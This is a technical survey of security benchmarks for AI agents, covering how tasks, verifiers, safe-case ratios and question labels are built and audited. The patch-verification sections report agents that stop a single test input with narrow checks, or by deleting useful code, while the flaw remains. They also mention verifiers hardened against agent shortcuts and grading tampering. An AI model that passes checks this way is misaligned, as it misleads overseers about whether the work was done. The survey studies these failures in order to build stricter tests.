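The November 2026 audit in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* covered every task. The auditors treated the flaw behind the original crash report as the intended one, and checked whether the description, the patch and the two program versions matched it. A language model assessed each task twice, and experts settled the 107 cases in which its two answers differed. They judged 338 tasks (22.4%) inconsistent:

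| Category | Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage inconsistency | A flaw that fits the description is still in the "repaired" version | 205 |
| Joint mismatch | The description and the patch both concern a different flaw | 110 |
| Misleading description | Only the description is wrong | 14 |
| Patch mismatch | Only the recorded patch is wrong | 9 |

Most coverage inconsistencies, 178 of the 205, come from incomplete repairs. One involves rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images. Its developers added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the matching code for green ones, which they fixed in a later commit. GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, submitted an input that crashed the old version in the right place. The input also crashed the "repaired" version, apparently through the green-pixel code, so CyberGym rejected it. In the other 27 tasks, the repair worked,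 but the description was broad enough to fit a second, unfixed flaw.

In a joint mismatch, an agent that follows the description will look for the wrong flaw. One task concerns QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware. Its crash report describes a memory error in a simulated network card, but the recorded fix changes how QEMU loads programs. The auditors traced this mismatch to ARVO's record, which links the crash to the wrong commit. CyberGym's descriptions come from commit messages, so a wrong commit can produce a wrong description that matches the wrong patch.

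The total of 338 is uncertain because the auditors mostly read the code without running it. In a blind review of 90 tasks on which the model's two answers had agreed, reviewers changed two labels from inconsistent to consistent. They found no missed problems among 40 tasks labelled consistent, but the sample is small, and the true error rate in that group could still be as high as 7.5%.

### The right crash pattern from the wrong flaw

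An input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one may not have triggered the intended flaw, because the two versions may differ by more than one repair. In a task based on HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on screen, the intended flaw was in the code that reads tables for substituting characters. GLM-5.3's input instead crashed the code that reads font outlines. The repaired version also included a fix for that flaw, so the answer passed.

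To see how often this happened, the auditors examined GLM-5.3's final answers. They counted an answer as a hit if the error type and the three innermost project functions in its crash record matched the original report. They had a language model compare the causes of nearly all the other crashes. GLM-5.3 had passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%. The auditors judged that 1,187 of these answers triggered the intended flaw, 89 triggered another one, and 10 gave too little evidence to tell. Counting only the 1,187 lowers the score to 78.8%.

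Of the 89 answers that triggered another flaw, 39 came from tasks with no known inconsistency, so correcting the inconsistent tasks would not solve the whole problem. Some correct answers also scored zero. GLM-5.3 submitted 149 inputs that scored zero because they crashed both versions, and the auditors judged that 20 of them had triggered the intended flaw in the old version.

Builders can use a stricter rule, but it may reject correct answers. SEC-bench requires the sanitizer to report the right type of error in the expected place, which would probably have excluded the HarfBuzz answer. But one flaw can crash a program in several places. In one CyberGym task, GLM-5.3 caused a crash in a different function from the original crash, but the auditors traced both to the same mistake. Lee and colleagues, who built SEC-bench Pro, propose having a language model judge the PoCs instead of using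 fixed rules. Such a judge can consider the cause of a crash, but it may misidentify it.

GLM-5.3 passed 234 of the 338 inconsistent tasks, and the auditors judged that it had triggered the intended flaw in 178 of those passes, so the audit does not show that 22.4% of CyberGym results are wrong. The auditors studied one run of one model and did not rerun it on corrected tasks, and nobody independently checked their verdicts on its answers. The audit therefore does not show that other models' scores should fall by the same 6.6 points, or that their ranking would change.

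GLM-5.3 also passed 71.7% of the tasks with a coverage inconsistency and 63.6% of those with a joint mismatch, compared with 90.0% of the consistent tasks, but the inconsistent tasks may have been harder. Some of the rejected answers are also defensible, because an agent in the main setting sees the description but not the crash report and could reasonably answer with any flaw it finds that fits the description. The auditors recommend that a benchmark specify whether agents must find one specific flaw or any flaw that fits.

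### Why one PoC is a weak test of a repair

In a repair task, the input stays the same and the model changes the program. SEC-bench accepts a patch if the program still compiles and the original PoC no longer triggers a sanitizer report.

Two bad patches to `parse_record`, the function with the 64-byte buffer, would pass this check. The PoC is a message that declares a length of 65,535 bytes. One patch rejects only that exact length, so a declared length of 65,534 would still overflow the buffer. The other rejects every message, so the function would no longer do anything useful.

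*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes four checks by the question each one answers:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Build | Does the program still compile? |
| PoC | Does the known input still crash it? |
| Existing tests | Do the tests written before the repair still pass? |
| Developer's test | Does the program behave as its developers intended on inputs close to the flaw? |

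Existing tests would catch the patch that rejects every message, if at least one of them sends a valid message. They would probably miss the patch that rejects only a declared length of 65,535. A developer's test that declares a length of 65 would catch it, but most fix commits do not include a test.

Builders can also undo the patch and check that the PoC works again. If it does, the crash is less likely to have stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a change in the test environment. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), all 23 model-written patches passed this three-step test, but the researchers relied on the model's own record of the runs and did not repeat them. They caution that the test does not measure whether a repair is complete or whether maintainers would accept it.

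### PatchBench's stricter checks

Shen and colleagues saw Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pass 97.3% of SEC-bench's tasks when running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The best result in the 2025 SEC-bench paper was 34.0%. Besides the likely memorised fixes, they noticed that 81% of Codex's patches changed a function listed in the crash report. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside the functions in that report, but 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a listed function and stopped the PoC.

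One such flaw was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler used the wrong limit when deciding whether to pack a function's arguments into a list. A later part of the program relied on that list existing and read the wrong memory. The developers corrected the limit, but the agent added a check where the program had crashed. The check protected one operation but left similar ones exposed. The compiler also still used the wrong limit, so some inputs that did not crash the program could silently give wrong results.

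PatchBench contains 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, all based on flaws that developers fixed outside the functions in the crash report. The team wrote a reference patch for each task, starting from the developers' fix and removing unrelated changes. It then generated test inputs with two ten-minute rounds of fuzzing, one that stayed close to the original PoC and one that explored more widely. The first round added a median of 33 crashing inputs per flaw, and the second added four.

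To pass, a patched program must meet four conditions:

- It handles every crashing input without a sanitizer error.
- It handles ordinary inputs without a new sanitizer error.
- It gives the same output on ordinary inputs as the program with the reference patch.
- It passes every project test that the program with the reference patch passes.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents. The table shows five of them, including two that ran on OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, and changed places under the stricter checks:

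| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops all crashing inputs | Meets all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the original PoC, but only 45.3% met every condition. The single-PoC test was also a poor way to rank the agents. GPT-5 scored more than 18 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash on that test but solved slightly fewer tasks.

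The figures in each row describe the same patches, so the difference between them comes entirely from the checks. The difference would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of flaws, because PatchBench deliberately selects flaws for which a patch at the crash site is likely to be wrong. The figures therefore don't establish that only about 59% of Codex's SEC-bench patches were sound.

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original PoC but failed another check. In 41 of them, it added a narrow check near the crash that other inputs could get around. Some agents removed useful code instead. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, an agent called Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

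Comparing outputs could reject a good patch that merely behaves differently from the reference. Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none had properly fixed the flaw. The checks are still slightly too lenient, as a manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed had left part of the underlying flaw in place. Counting these as failures would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

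More searching can expose more bad patches. The system in *P2Patch* (2026) treats each accepted patch as a new target and looks for another way to trigger the same flaw. It succeeded in 41% of runs on 101 CVEs in C, C++ and Java programs. The paper describes the method as limited testing, not proof that a patch is complete. An expert can also look for the underlying mistake directly, but *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such reviews as usually reliable but too labour-intensive for large numbers of patches.

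### CWE-bench's rule and its verifiers

For CWE-bench, in which agents must find the flaws as well as repair them, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues start from an open-source repository that once had a real CVE and inject new vulnerabilities into it. They write exploits for the injected flaws, along with tests of what the software is supposed to do. An agent has an hour for each attempt, and the reward for the code it leaves behind is

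R = S × F.

S is 1 if the patched code blocks the exploits and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the tests of normal behaviour pass and 0 otherwise. The reward is the product of the two, so an agent needs both. For example, a file server may let attackers read private files through several of its functions. An agent that repairs all but one of them gets S = 0, and one that switches off downloads altogether gets S = 1 but F = 0, so both receive a reward of zero.

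This all-or-nothing rule makes the verifier's quality very important, since one bad check can turn a correct repair into a zero. The builders reviewed every task by hand against six requirements:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Realistic instruction | The instruction reads like a real request, not a test |
| Inferable requirements | An agent can work out everything the verifier will check from the instruction |
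| Behaviour, not structure | The verifier tests what the code does, not whether it resembles one particular fix |
| Reference and baseline | The reference patch passes and the unrepaired repository fails |
| Preserved functionality | The original functions still work after a correct fix |
| No memorised fixes | The verifier rejects the published fix for the original CVE |

The last requirement depends on injection. The injected flaws differ from the original CVE, so an agent that reproduces the published fix leaves at least one of them open. Collinear AI (2026), the company behind CWE-bench, describes a task in which three of four leading agents fixed the publicly documented ways to bypass a check for cancelled access tokens, but scored zero because they missed a new bypass that the builders had added.

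The builders also used panels of language-model judges to look for faults in the verifiers. Each judge worked in its own copy of a patched repository, where it could read the code, run the tests and see the verifier's result. It accepted a patch only if the patch met five criteria:

- It closed the flaw.
- It kept legitimate functions working.
- It blocked variants of the attack.
- It repaired the software without tampering with the grading.
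- It left a program that could be built and run.

When the judges and the verifier disagreed, people reviewed the attempt. If the verifier had accepted an incomplete repair, the builders added tests. If it had rejected a valid repair, they replaced the faulty check with one based on behaviour. The judges do not affect the final score. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite evidence that model judges can agree with one another and still disagree with the results of running the code. Shen and colleagues report how often their verifiers are still wrong for PatchBench, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do not report this for their corrected verifiers.

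Verifiers for attack tasks need similar correction. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe revising their benchmark of attacks on web applications to close shortcuts available to agents and to accept legitimate solutions that the grading had missed.

CWE-bench's leading scores in November 2026 were:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% |
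| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% |

Pass@4 is the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts. The four pass@1 scores are too close to establish a ranking, but the agents differ in consistency. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks on all four attempts, more than any other agent, but gained the least from retrying. Twenty of the 250 tasks were not solved by any of the eleven agents tested.

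These scores depend on more than repair skill, because each model ran in a particular coding tool and an attempt counted as a failure if the model's provider refused the request, for example because a safety filter blocked it. The scores also cannot be compared with the top score of 47% on CWE-bench's first version in September, because that version had only 100 tasks and the models tested were different.

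### Flaws that running the code cannot settle

Some of the limits of these datasets come from relying on sanitizers rather than from running the code. CyberGym and SEC-bench use sanitizers to recognise memory errors, so they cannot grade a flaw in a program's access rules. CWE-bench can grade such flaws because its builders wrote separate tests for each task. Its tasks include missing permission checks and failures to reject revoked security certificates, neither of which would crash a program.

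Other weaknesses have no exploit that could confirm a repair, so a person has to judge whether a change has fixed them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed all 956 active CWE entries and identified three such groups. The largest contains 115 weaknesses in code quality, such as unused code, excessive complexity and missing documentation. These may make mistakes more likely, but an attacker cannot exploit them on their own. Another nine concern the user interface, such as a missing warning or two characters that look alike, where the harm depends on what a person notices. Two more concern the behaviour of machine-learning models.

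Hardware flaws are different, because builders could test them in a simulator. CWE-bench doesn't cover them, but they could fit the same format.

A verifier also needs a definition of wrong behaviour. If a program breaks a rule that nobody wrote down, the dataset's builders must decide what the rule is before they can write a test for it. The result then depends on their judgement, even though the scoring is automatic.

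Race conditions can be tested in principle, but they depend on timing and may not appear in a given run. When Mei and colleagues tried their method on 100 reported bugs in the Linux kernel, 20 of the programs built and ran but did not crash in the time allowed, typically because the bug was a race condition. Repairs are hard to grade for the same reason. If a patched program does not crash, the patch may have worked, or the timing that triggers the bug may not have occurred.

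## Adding safe cases in realistic proportion

If a dataset contained only vulnerable code, a detector could get a perfect score by calling everything vulnerable. Dataset builders therefore add safe cases to measure how often a model raises a false alarm. Safe cases are harder to label than vulnerable ones, because a failed attack does not prove that code is safe.

### What a "safe" label means

Most "safe" labels mean only that nobody has reported a flaw. In their 2021 review, Croft and colleagues pointed out that the safe class also includes code with flaws that have been found but not fixed, because projects rarely disclose those. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) calls functions with no known flaw "uncertain" instead of "safe".

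Some of these labels are wrong. Le, Du and Babar (2024), in *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?*, took 24,871 functions that BigVul and Devign label vulnerable and used an algorithm to trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them. Any version of the function between that commit and the repair should contain the same flaw. They found 100,236 such versions, 5,070 of which matched functions that the datasets label safe. Two of the researchers checked 140 of the older versions by hand and judged that nine did not contain the flaw.

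One example is a function in FFmpeg, the video-processing project, that used a variable before giving it a value. The mistake remained for 14 years while 258 commits changed other parts of the function. Devign includes one of the flawed versions as a safe case because it came from a commit that did not fix a vulnerability.

Devign accounts for 4,551 of the 5,070 matches, or almost 19% of its safe functions. That figure is probably too high, because audits found that many of Devign's supposed security fixes did not fix security flaws, so the older versions were not vulnerable. But the method finds only flaws that developers later repaired, so it misses undiscovered ones.

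### Where builders get safe cases

The easiest safe cases to collect are functions that a security fix left unchanged. BigVul takes them from the files that the fix changed, and they also make up most of PrimeVul's 228,800 safe functions. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) argues that most harmless code is easy to dismiss, which makes models look better than they are. For example, correctly clearing a function like `print_totals` doesn't show that a model can judge `parse_record`.

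The repaired version of a vulnerable function is a harder test. PrimeVul has 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that share at least 80% of their text, and a model gets a pair right only if it labels both versions correctly. A model that reacts to a risky-looking call will usually label both versions the same. However, a repair can be incomplete or add a new flaw. The repaired `parse_record`, for example, may still read past the end of a message. Feiglin and Dar add that the repair may reveal the answer, since a conspicuous new check suggests that somebody has already fixed the code.

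Builders can also use a scanner's false alarms as safe cases. This code at least looks suspicious enough to trigger a warning, and analysts have to sort through such warnings in practice. It is hard to know, though, whether a warning is false. D2A treats a warning as a false alarm if it remains after a fix, but the warning may point to a different flaw that nobody has repaired.

Finally, builders can write safe code that looks risky. They know which protection makes it safe, although the result may not resemble code that developers write.

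### SastBench

SastBench tests whether agents can sort a scanner's warnings into real flaws and false alarms. Its 299 real flaws come from CVE records published after February 2025, later than the training data of the models tested. For the false alarms, Feiglin and Dar ran the free edition of Semgrep, a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns, on the pre-repair versions of the same projects. They dropped any warning that had the same weakness type as the known flaw or was in the same function as a known flaw. They grouped the rest by weakness type, which gave 2,438 cases that they assumed were false alarms.

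About 11% of SastBench's cases are real flaws, which is within the 8% to 30% range that Feiglin and Dar cite for real scanners. The agent receives the whole repository and the flagged lines, and decides whether the flaw is real.

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

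TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms, TN the number of safe cases correctly cleared, and FN the number of flaws missed. The best of 12 combinations of model and agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt written by a security researcher, scored only 0.148. It recognised 58% of the real flaws, but 17% of its alarms were right, compared with 11% for picking cases at random. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

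Another weakness of SastBench is that its real flaws and false alarms come from different sources, so a model might learn to recognise the source instead of judging the code. To test this, Feiglin and Dar trained five simple classifiers on the text of three quarters of the cases and tested them on the rest, which came from other repositories. They describe the classifiers' success as limited, but the best scored an MCC of 0.26, and all five did at least as well as the best agent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents had no training on SastBench's cases, but the results still suggest that the text of a case partly reveals its source.

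### The AWS Deception Benchmark

The Deception Benchmark from Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes safe code that AWS wrote to look vulnerable. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the benchmark's release in September. It has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, and 9,695 of the samples count towards the score. About half are vulnerable.

AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes two kinds of scored sample. In 6,988 samples, a small change in the code separates the vulnerable version from the safe one. For example, the vulnerable version of a web page may put a visitor's input into a database query, which often lets an attacker alter the query, while the safe version passes the input separately to prevent this. In the other 2,707, the code stays the same but its surroundings differ, such as when a network rule blocks the connection an attack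 needs.

AWS tested each sample on leading models and discarded those that the models found easy. Several reviewers then checked every label without seeing each other's answers or the reasoning behind the label. If they could not settle a dispute, people reviewed the sample. AWS moved samples with disputed labels to an unscored pool rather than correct the labels, and repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples. A final human review of 100 random samples found no errors, although the true error rate could be as high as 3%. Removing disputed samples keeps wrong labels out of the score, but it probably also removes some of the most debatable cases.

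AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. One asked directly for a verdict, and the other, called "proof of exploit", made models much less willing to call code vulnerable. The results for three of the models were:

| Model | Prompt | Safe code flagged | Flaws missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 41.5% | 5.2% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% | 79.3% |
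| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 81.0% | 1.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 92.5% | 0.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof of exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% | 58.9% |

AWS considers a model fit for production only if both error rates are below 10%, and none of the 12 models met this standard with either prompt. With the direct prompt, they flagged between 41.5% and 99% of the safe code.

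AWS kept only the samples that models found difficult, so these rates do not show how often the models would raise false alarms on ordinary code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes its own specialised model, reports that leading general models flagged 15% to 46% of safe functions. The two tests used different models, so the choice of samples may explain only part of the gap between their rates.

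The models also had to answer in one step, without tools. AWS did not test systems that check their own findings, but doubts that checking would be enough. An agent can confirm an attack by running it, but has no equivalent way to confirm that code is safe.

AWS calls this the first benchmark to measure whether models can tell real flaws from false alarms, but SastBench and the pairs in PrimeVul tested the same ability earlier.

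### How the base rate changes the result

The base rate is the share of cases in real use that are truly vulnerable. Suppose a detector catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of safe code. If *r* is the share of flaws it catches, *f* the share of safe code it flags and *π* the base rate, then its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

The table applies the same detector to two sets of 3,400 functions. One is half vulnerable, and the other has PrimeVul's ratio of roughly one vulnerable function to 33 safe ones:

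| | Half vulnerable | One to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 1,700 | 100 |
| Safe functions | 1,700 | 3,300 |
| Correct alarms | 1,530 | 90 |
| False alarms | 85 | 165 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 35.3% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| F1 | 92.3% | 50.7% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second, there is so much more safe code that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumbers the real flaws it catches.

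Published results can mislead in the same way. The specialised model in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* had a precision of 90.4% and an F1 score of 0.873, and it flagged 9.7% of safe functions. These figures imply that it caught about 84% of the flaws and that roughly half the test functions were vulnerable. If there were 33 safe functions for every vulnerable one, the same error rates would reduce its precision to about 21%.

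PrimeVul takes all its safe functions from commits that repaired a flaw, so vulnerable functions are probably rarer across a whole program than in the dataset. If one function in 1,000 were vulnerable, fewer than 2% of the example detector's alarms would be correct. If the detector instead sorted warnings from a scanner, at SastBench's ratio of about one real flaw to eight false warnings, about 69% of its alarms would be correct. The right proportion therefore depends on what the model will be used to check.

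### Which measures show the problem

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides the problem almost completely. In the example, it rises even as precision falls sharply, because most of the answers now concern safe code. A detector that never raised an alarm would score even higher, at 97.1%. Models in published tests have also scored below this baseline. In 2024, Ding and colleagues measured 96.9% accuracy for CodeBERT, a small older model, on PrimeVul, where calling every function safe would have scored 97.3%. On SastBench, the most accurate agent scored 68%, while dismissing every warning would have scored 89%.

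Precision and F1 show the problem only if the test has a realistic share of safe cases. Nong and colleagues cite a model whose F1 score differed by over 36% between balanced and imbalanced versions of the same data.

Another drawback of F1 is that it combines missed flaws and false alarms in one number. In the one-to-33 example, the detector has an F1 of 50.7% with 90 correct alarms and 165 false ones. A detector with 36 correct alarms and six false ones would have the same score. A small team might well prefer the second detector, because the team could not investigate 165 false alarms.

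Ding and colleagues propose the Vulnerability Detection Score, which is the share of flaws a detector misses when it is set to flag no more than 0.5% of safe code. With one flawed sample for every 33 safe ones, that limit allows about 17 false alarms for every 100 real flaws. CodeBERT had an accuracy of 95.6% and an F1 of 62.9% on BigVul, but under this limit it missed 81.8% of the flaws.

This score requires a detector with an adjustable threshold. For a model that only answers yes or no, builders can report the two error rates separately, as AWS did. GPT-5.4 with the proof-of-exploit prompt and Claude Opus 5 with the direct prompt had almost the same accuracy, but one missed a third of the flaws and the other flagged over 40% of the safe code.

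### The case for balanced sets

Balanced sets make better use of a small budget. A realistic set of 100 functions would contain about three vulnerable ones, so catching one more would raise the detection rate by 33 percentage points. With 50 vulnerable and 50 safe functions, builders can estimate both error rates, then use the formula above to calculate precision at any base rate.

This calculation works only if the safe cases resemble those the model will be used on. Using AWS's false-alarm rates in the formula would make the models look worse than they are on ordinary code.

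Fifty safe cases are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. If a detector flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%. With 33 safe cases for every vulnerable one, that rate would produce almost two false alarms for every real flaw. Adding safe cases therefore makes a test more informative even when builders cannot find more vulnerable ones.

Balanced pairs can also show whether a model detects the change that makes a function safe or vulnerable. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, labelled both functions correctly in only 2.3% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. It labelled both functions safe in 88.3% of pairs, perhaps partly because almost all its training examples were safe.

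*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) warns that training on such imbalanced data biases models towards the safe class, which is a reason to balance training sets. Ding and colleagues tried to correct for the imbalance by penalising mistakes on vulnerable functions more heavily. This raised F1 slightly, but the model still missed about 90% of flaws under the 0.5% limit.

Builders can include test sets with different proportions of safe cases. PrimeVul has a full test set of 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions, and a paired test set with 564 of each.

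## Writing questions and labelling analysts' tasks

In many security tasks the answer is text or a category, so a verifier can't check it by running a program. For example, an analyst may have to name the group behind an attack or decide whether an alert matters. For these tasks, dataset builders have to write questions, record answers and compare a model's answer with the recorded one. Language models now help with all three.

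### Writing knowledge questions

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024) built *SecBench*, a set of 47,910 questions, in two stages. They first used scripts to extract 10,551 multiple-choice questions from exams, books and similar sources, then held a public contest for question writers, which added 34,272 multiple-choice questions and 3,087 short-answer ones. Experienced security professionals graded the quality of each entry, and an automatic filter removed duplicates and incomplete entries that the graders had missed.

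The questions came with answers but without labels for topic or difficulty. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4 assign each question to one of nine domains and mark it as testing either knowledge or reasoning. They instructed GPT-4 to count any question involving specific code or a Linux command as reasoning, so a model that only remembers what a command does gets credit for reasoning. Even so, 90.8% of the multiple-choice questions were labelled as knowledge. The team checked a small random sample of the labels by hand but does not report the sample's size or how many labels were wrong.

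Other builders had a language model write the questions. *CTIBench* (2024) introduced CTI-Bench, which tests threat intelligence, or knowledge about attackers and their methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Academics Develop Testing Benchmark for LLMs in Cyber Threat Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 created its multiple-choice questions. The 2,500 questions draw on sources including NIST publications and the EU's data-protection law, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025). For CyberMetric, experts spent over 200 hours validating questions and answers. The technical report uses only the 500-question version, because ChatGPT generated the questions in the larger versions and they had no additional human validation.

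A question can also have a factually defensible answer that is hard to identify without the source. Stanford AIMS Lab shows a CTI-Bench item, with a solve rate of 0%, that asks which strategy "aims to create an allowlist for valid input". The recorded answer is "Assume all input is malicious". The CWE list's standard advice on input validation opens with those words and then recommends a list of acceptable inputs. A model that had memorized the passage could pick the recorded option, but knowing what an allowlist is gives little reason to choose it.

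### Taking answers from records and reports

CTI-Bench's other four tasks are closer to analysts' work:

| Task | Questions | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2,500 | One of four options |
| Root cause | 1,000 | The weakness type (CWE) behind a CVE |
| Severity | 1,000 | The ratings that make up a CVE's severity score |
| Attack techniques | 60 | The techniques in an incident description, as listed in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue |
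| Attribution | 50 | The group behind an attack, from a report with the name removed |

The two largest of these four rely on public vulnerability records, so the builders didn't have to label those 2,000 items themselves. But a CVE can have more than one defensible weakness type, and official bodies can disagree about severity. Berriche and colleagues give the example of CVE-2021-42141. CTI-Bench's recorded answer matches the NVD's own assessment, which rates the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The same NVD page also shows an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that limits the harm to availability. The CVE's description mentions only denial of service, so CISA's assessment fits it better, but a model that gives CISA's answer loses points.

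The two tasks based on reports are much smaller. In attribution, one question moves the score by two percentage points.

AthenaBench, a successor to CTI-Bench, removes duplicates and draws on live sources such as the NVD. It also adds a task in which the model recommends defences against an attack. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) notes that GPT models generated most of the attack scenarios for this task, with people involved at critical stages.

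Builders can instead start from the work of a real team. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) follows a threat-intelligence workflow in which analysts pick out relevant articles, search for more detail and draft a report. Security researchers supplied the reference answers. The selection stage has 488 articles and the search stage 55 web addresses, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026). That review calls *CyberThreat-Eval* the most realistic evaluation it covers, but points out that the material comes from a single organisation and that the builders published only part of the experts' criteria. Another organisation might well consider different articles relevant.

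### Building questions from an attack's logs

Alert triage also depends on judgement. In *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025) explain that junior analysts pass difficult cases to more experienced colleagues. The logs behind these decisions contain customers' data, so organisations can rarely publish them.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by simulating eight attacks on a fictional company's cloud systems. Each simulation imitated a real attack, such as a 2021 ransomware campaign. Monitoring software recorded the activity and its own alerts in 57 tables.

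The team first had a language model read about an incident and write questions, but the questions were generic and some had no definite answer. They then built a graph for each attack that linked every alert to the user accounts, internet addresses and other entities it mentioned. To produce a question, a script picks two alerts. A language model receives the first alert and two entities linked to it as background, then writes a question whose answer is an entity linked to the second alert. The shortest path through the graph becomes the reference solution.

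This method yielded 7,542 questions, 589 of which form the test set. Some attacks raised far more alerts than others and could have produced thousands of questions, so the team took at most 100 from each. Most test questions need only a short investigation. In 459 of the 589, the path has at most three links.

Agents investigate by querying the database. An agent that finds the answer gets a reward of 1, even if it took a different route from the reference solution. Otherwise, it gets 0.4 for finding the last intermediate step, 0.16 for the one before, and so on. The best average reward, 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5, includes this partial credit, so it can be higher than the share of questions the model answered correctly. None of the models tested is newer than 2025.

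Because the questions come from alerts, none can be based on an attack step that raised no alert. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents follow up on what the monitoring software flagged. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with different parts of the database. Its average reward was 0.260 with the full logs and alerts, 0.213 without the alerts, and 0.459 with the alerts alone.

### Grading with a language model

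Exact text matching would reject many correct answers. For SecBench's short-answer questions, Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare each response with the reference answer and give it up to ten points. As with the topic labels, they checked a sample by hand but did not report how often the grader was wrong.

Two of their results show why the error rate matters. GPT-4o mini graded its own answers and came second with 82.49%, just ahead of two models with 82.13%, so even a slight preference for its own wording could have decided that order. Llama-3-70B averaged 69% on the Chinese questions but 21% on the English ones. The much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 73% in English, so a fault in generating or grading the answers seems more likely than a real weakness. Few people would notice it in the overall average, because only about 80 of the 3,087 short-answer questions are in English.

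Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as their grader because agents often gave a correct answer within a longer sentence. The grader also accepts two candidate answers if one is right. Security experts told the team that narrowing a search to two addresses is still useful, though this rule rewards agents for hedging. A manual review of 132 submitted answers found no grading errors, so the true error rate is probably below about 2%. These answers are short strings such as account names, and grading a whole paragraph would be harder. The review covered only the grading, not whether the questions are sound.

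The most thorough check comes from Berriche and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4 to grade answers for their audit of security benchmarks. Because GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models they tested, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 437,508 of the same responses, excluding its own. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of them, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own grading than under Claude's. Human reviewers judged GPT-5.4's verdict correct in 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases. The two graders agreed so often partly because about 85% of the audit's grading decisions concerned multiple-choice questions.

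### Auditing the recorded answers

The September 2026 audit covered eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions. The ten models included commercial models, open-weight models and four specialised for security.

| Benchmark | Questions audited | Over 95% knowledge questions | Recorded answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (computer security) | 100 | Yes | 2 |
| CyberMetric | 500 | Yes | 0 |
| SecBench | 661 | Yes | 4 |
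| SecEval | 2,189 | No | 216 |
| SECURE | 2,502 | No | 33 |
| CTI-Bench | 4,610 | No | 37 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | No | 795 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | Yes | 53 |

The SecBench figure is small because the audit used only English questions, and Jing and colleagues have released just a fraction of the full set.

Berriche and colleagues classified a sample of 2,155 questions by majority vote of four language models. In four benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge, so a high score on these is weak evidence that a model can analyse an incident. These four contain almost two thirds of all the questions in the audit, mostly because of RedSage-Bench. The models classified AthenaBench as over 95% analytical, even though 3,000 of its 8,100 questions belong to a task that the audit describes as a knowledge test. These percentages are therefore best treated as estimates.

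The auditors then looked for wrong recorded answers. They flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same option and it differed from the recorded one. This produced 1,140 flags. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of them against authoritative sources such as the NVD and internet standards:

| Result of the check | Questions |
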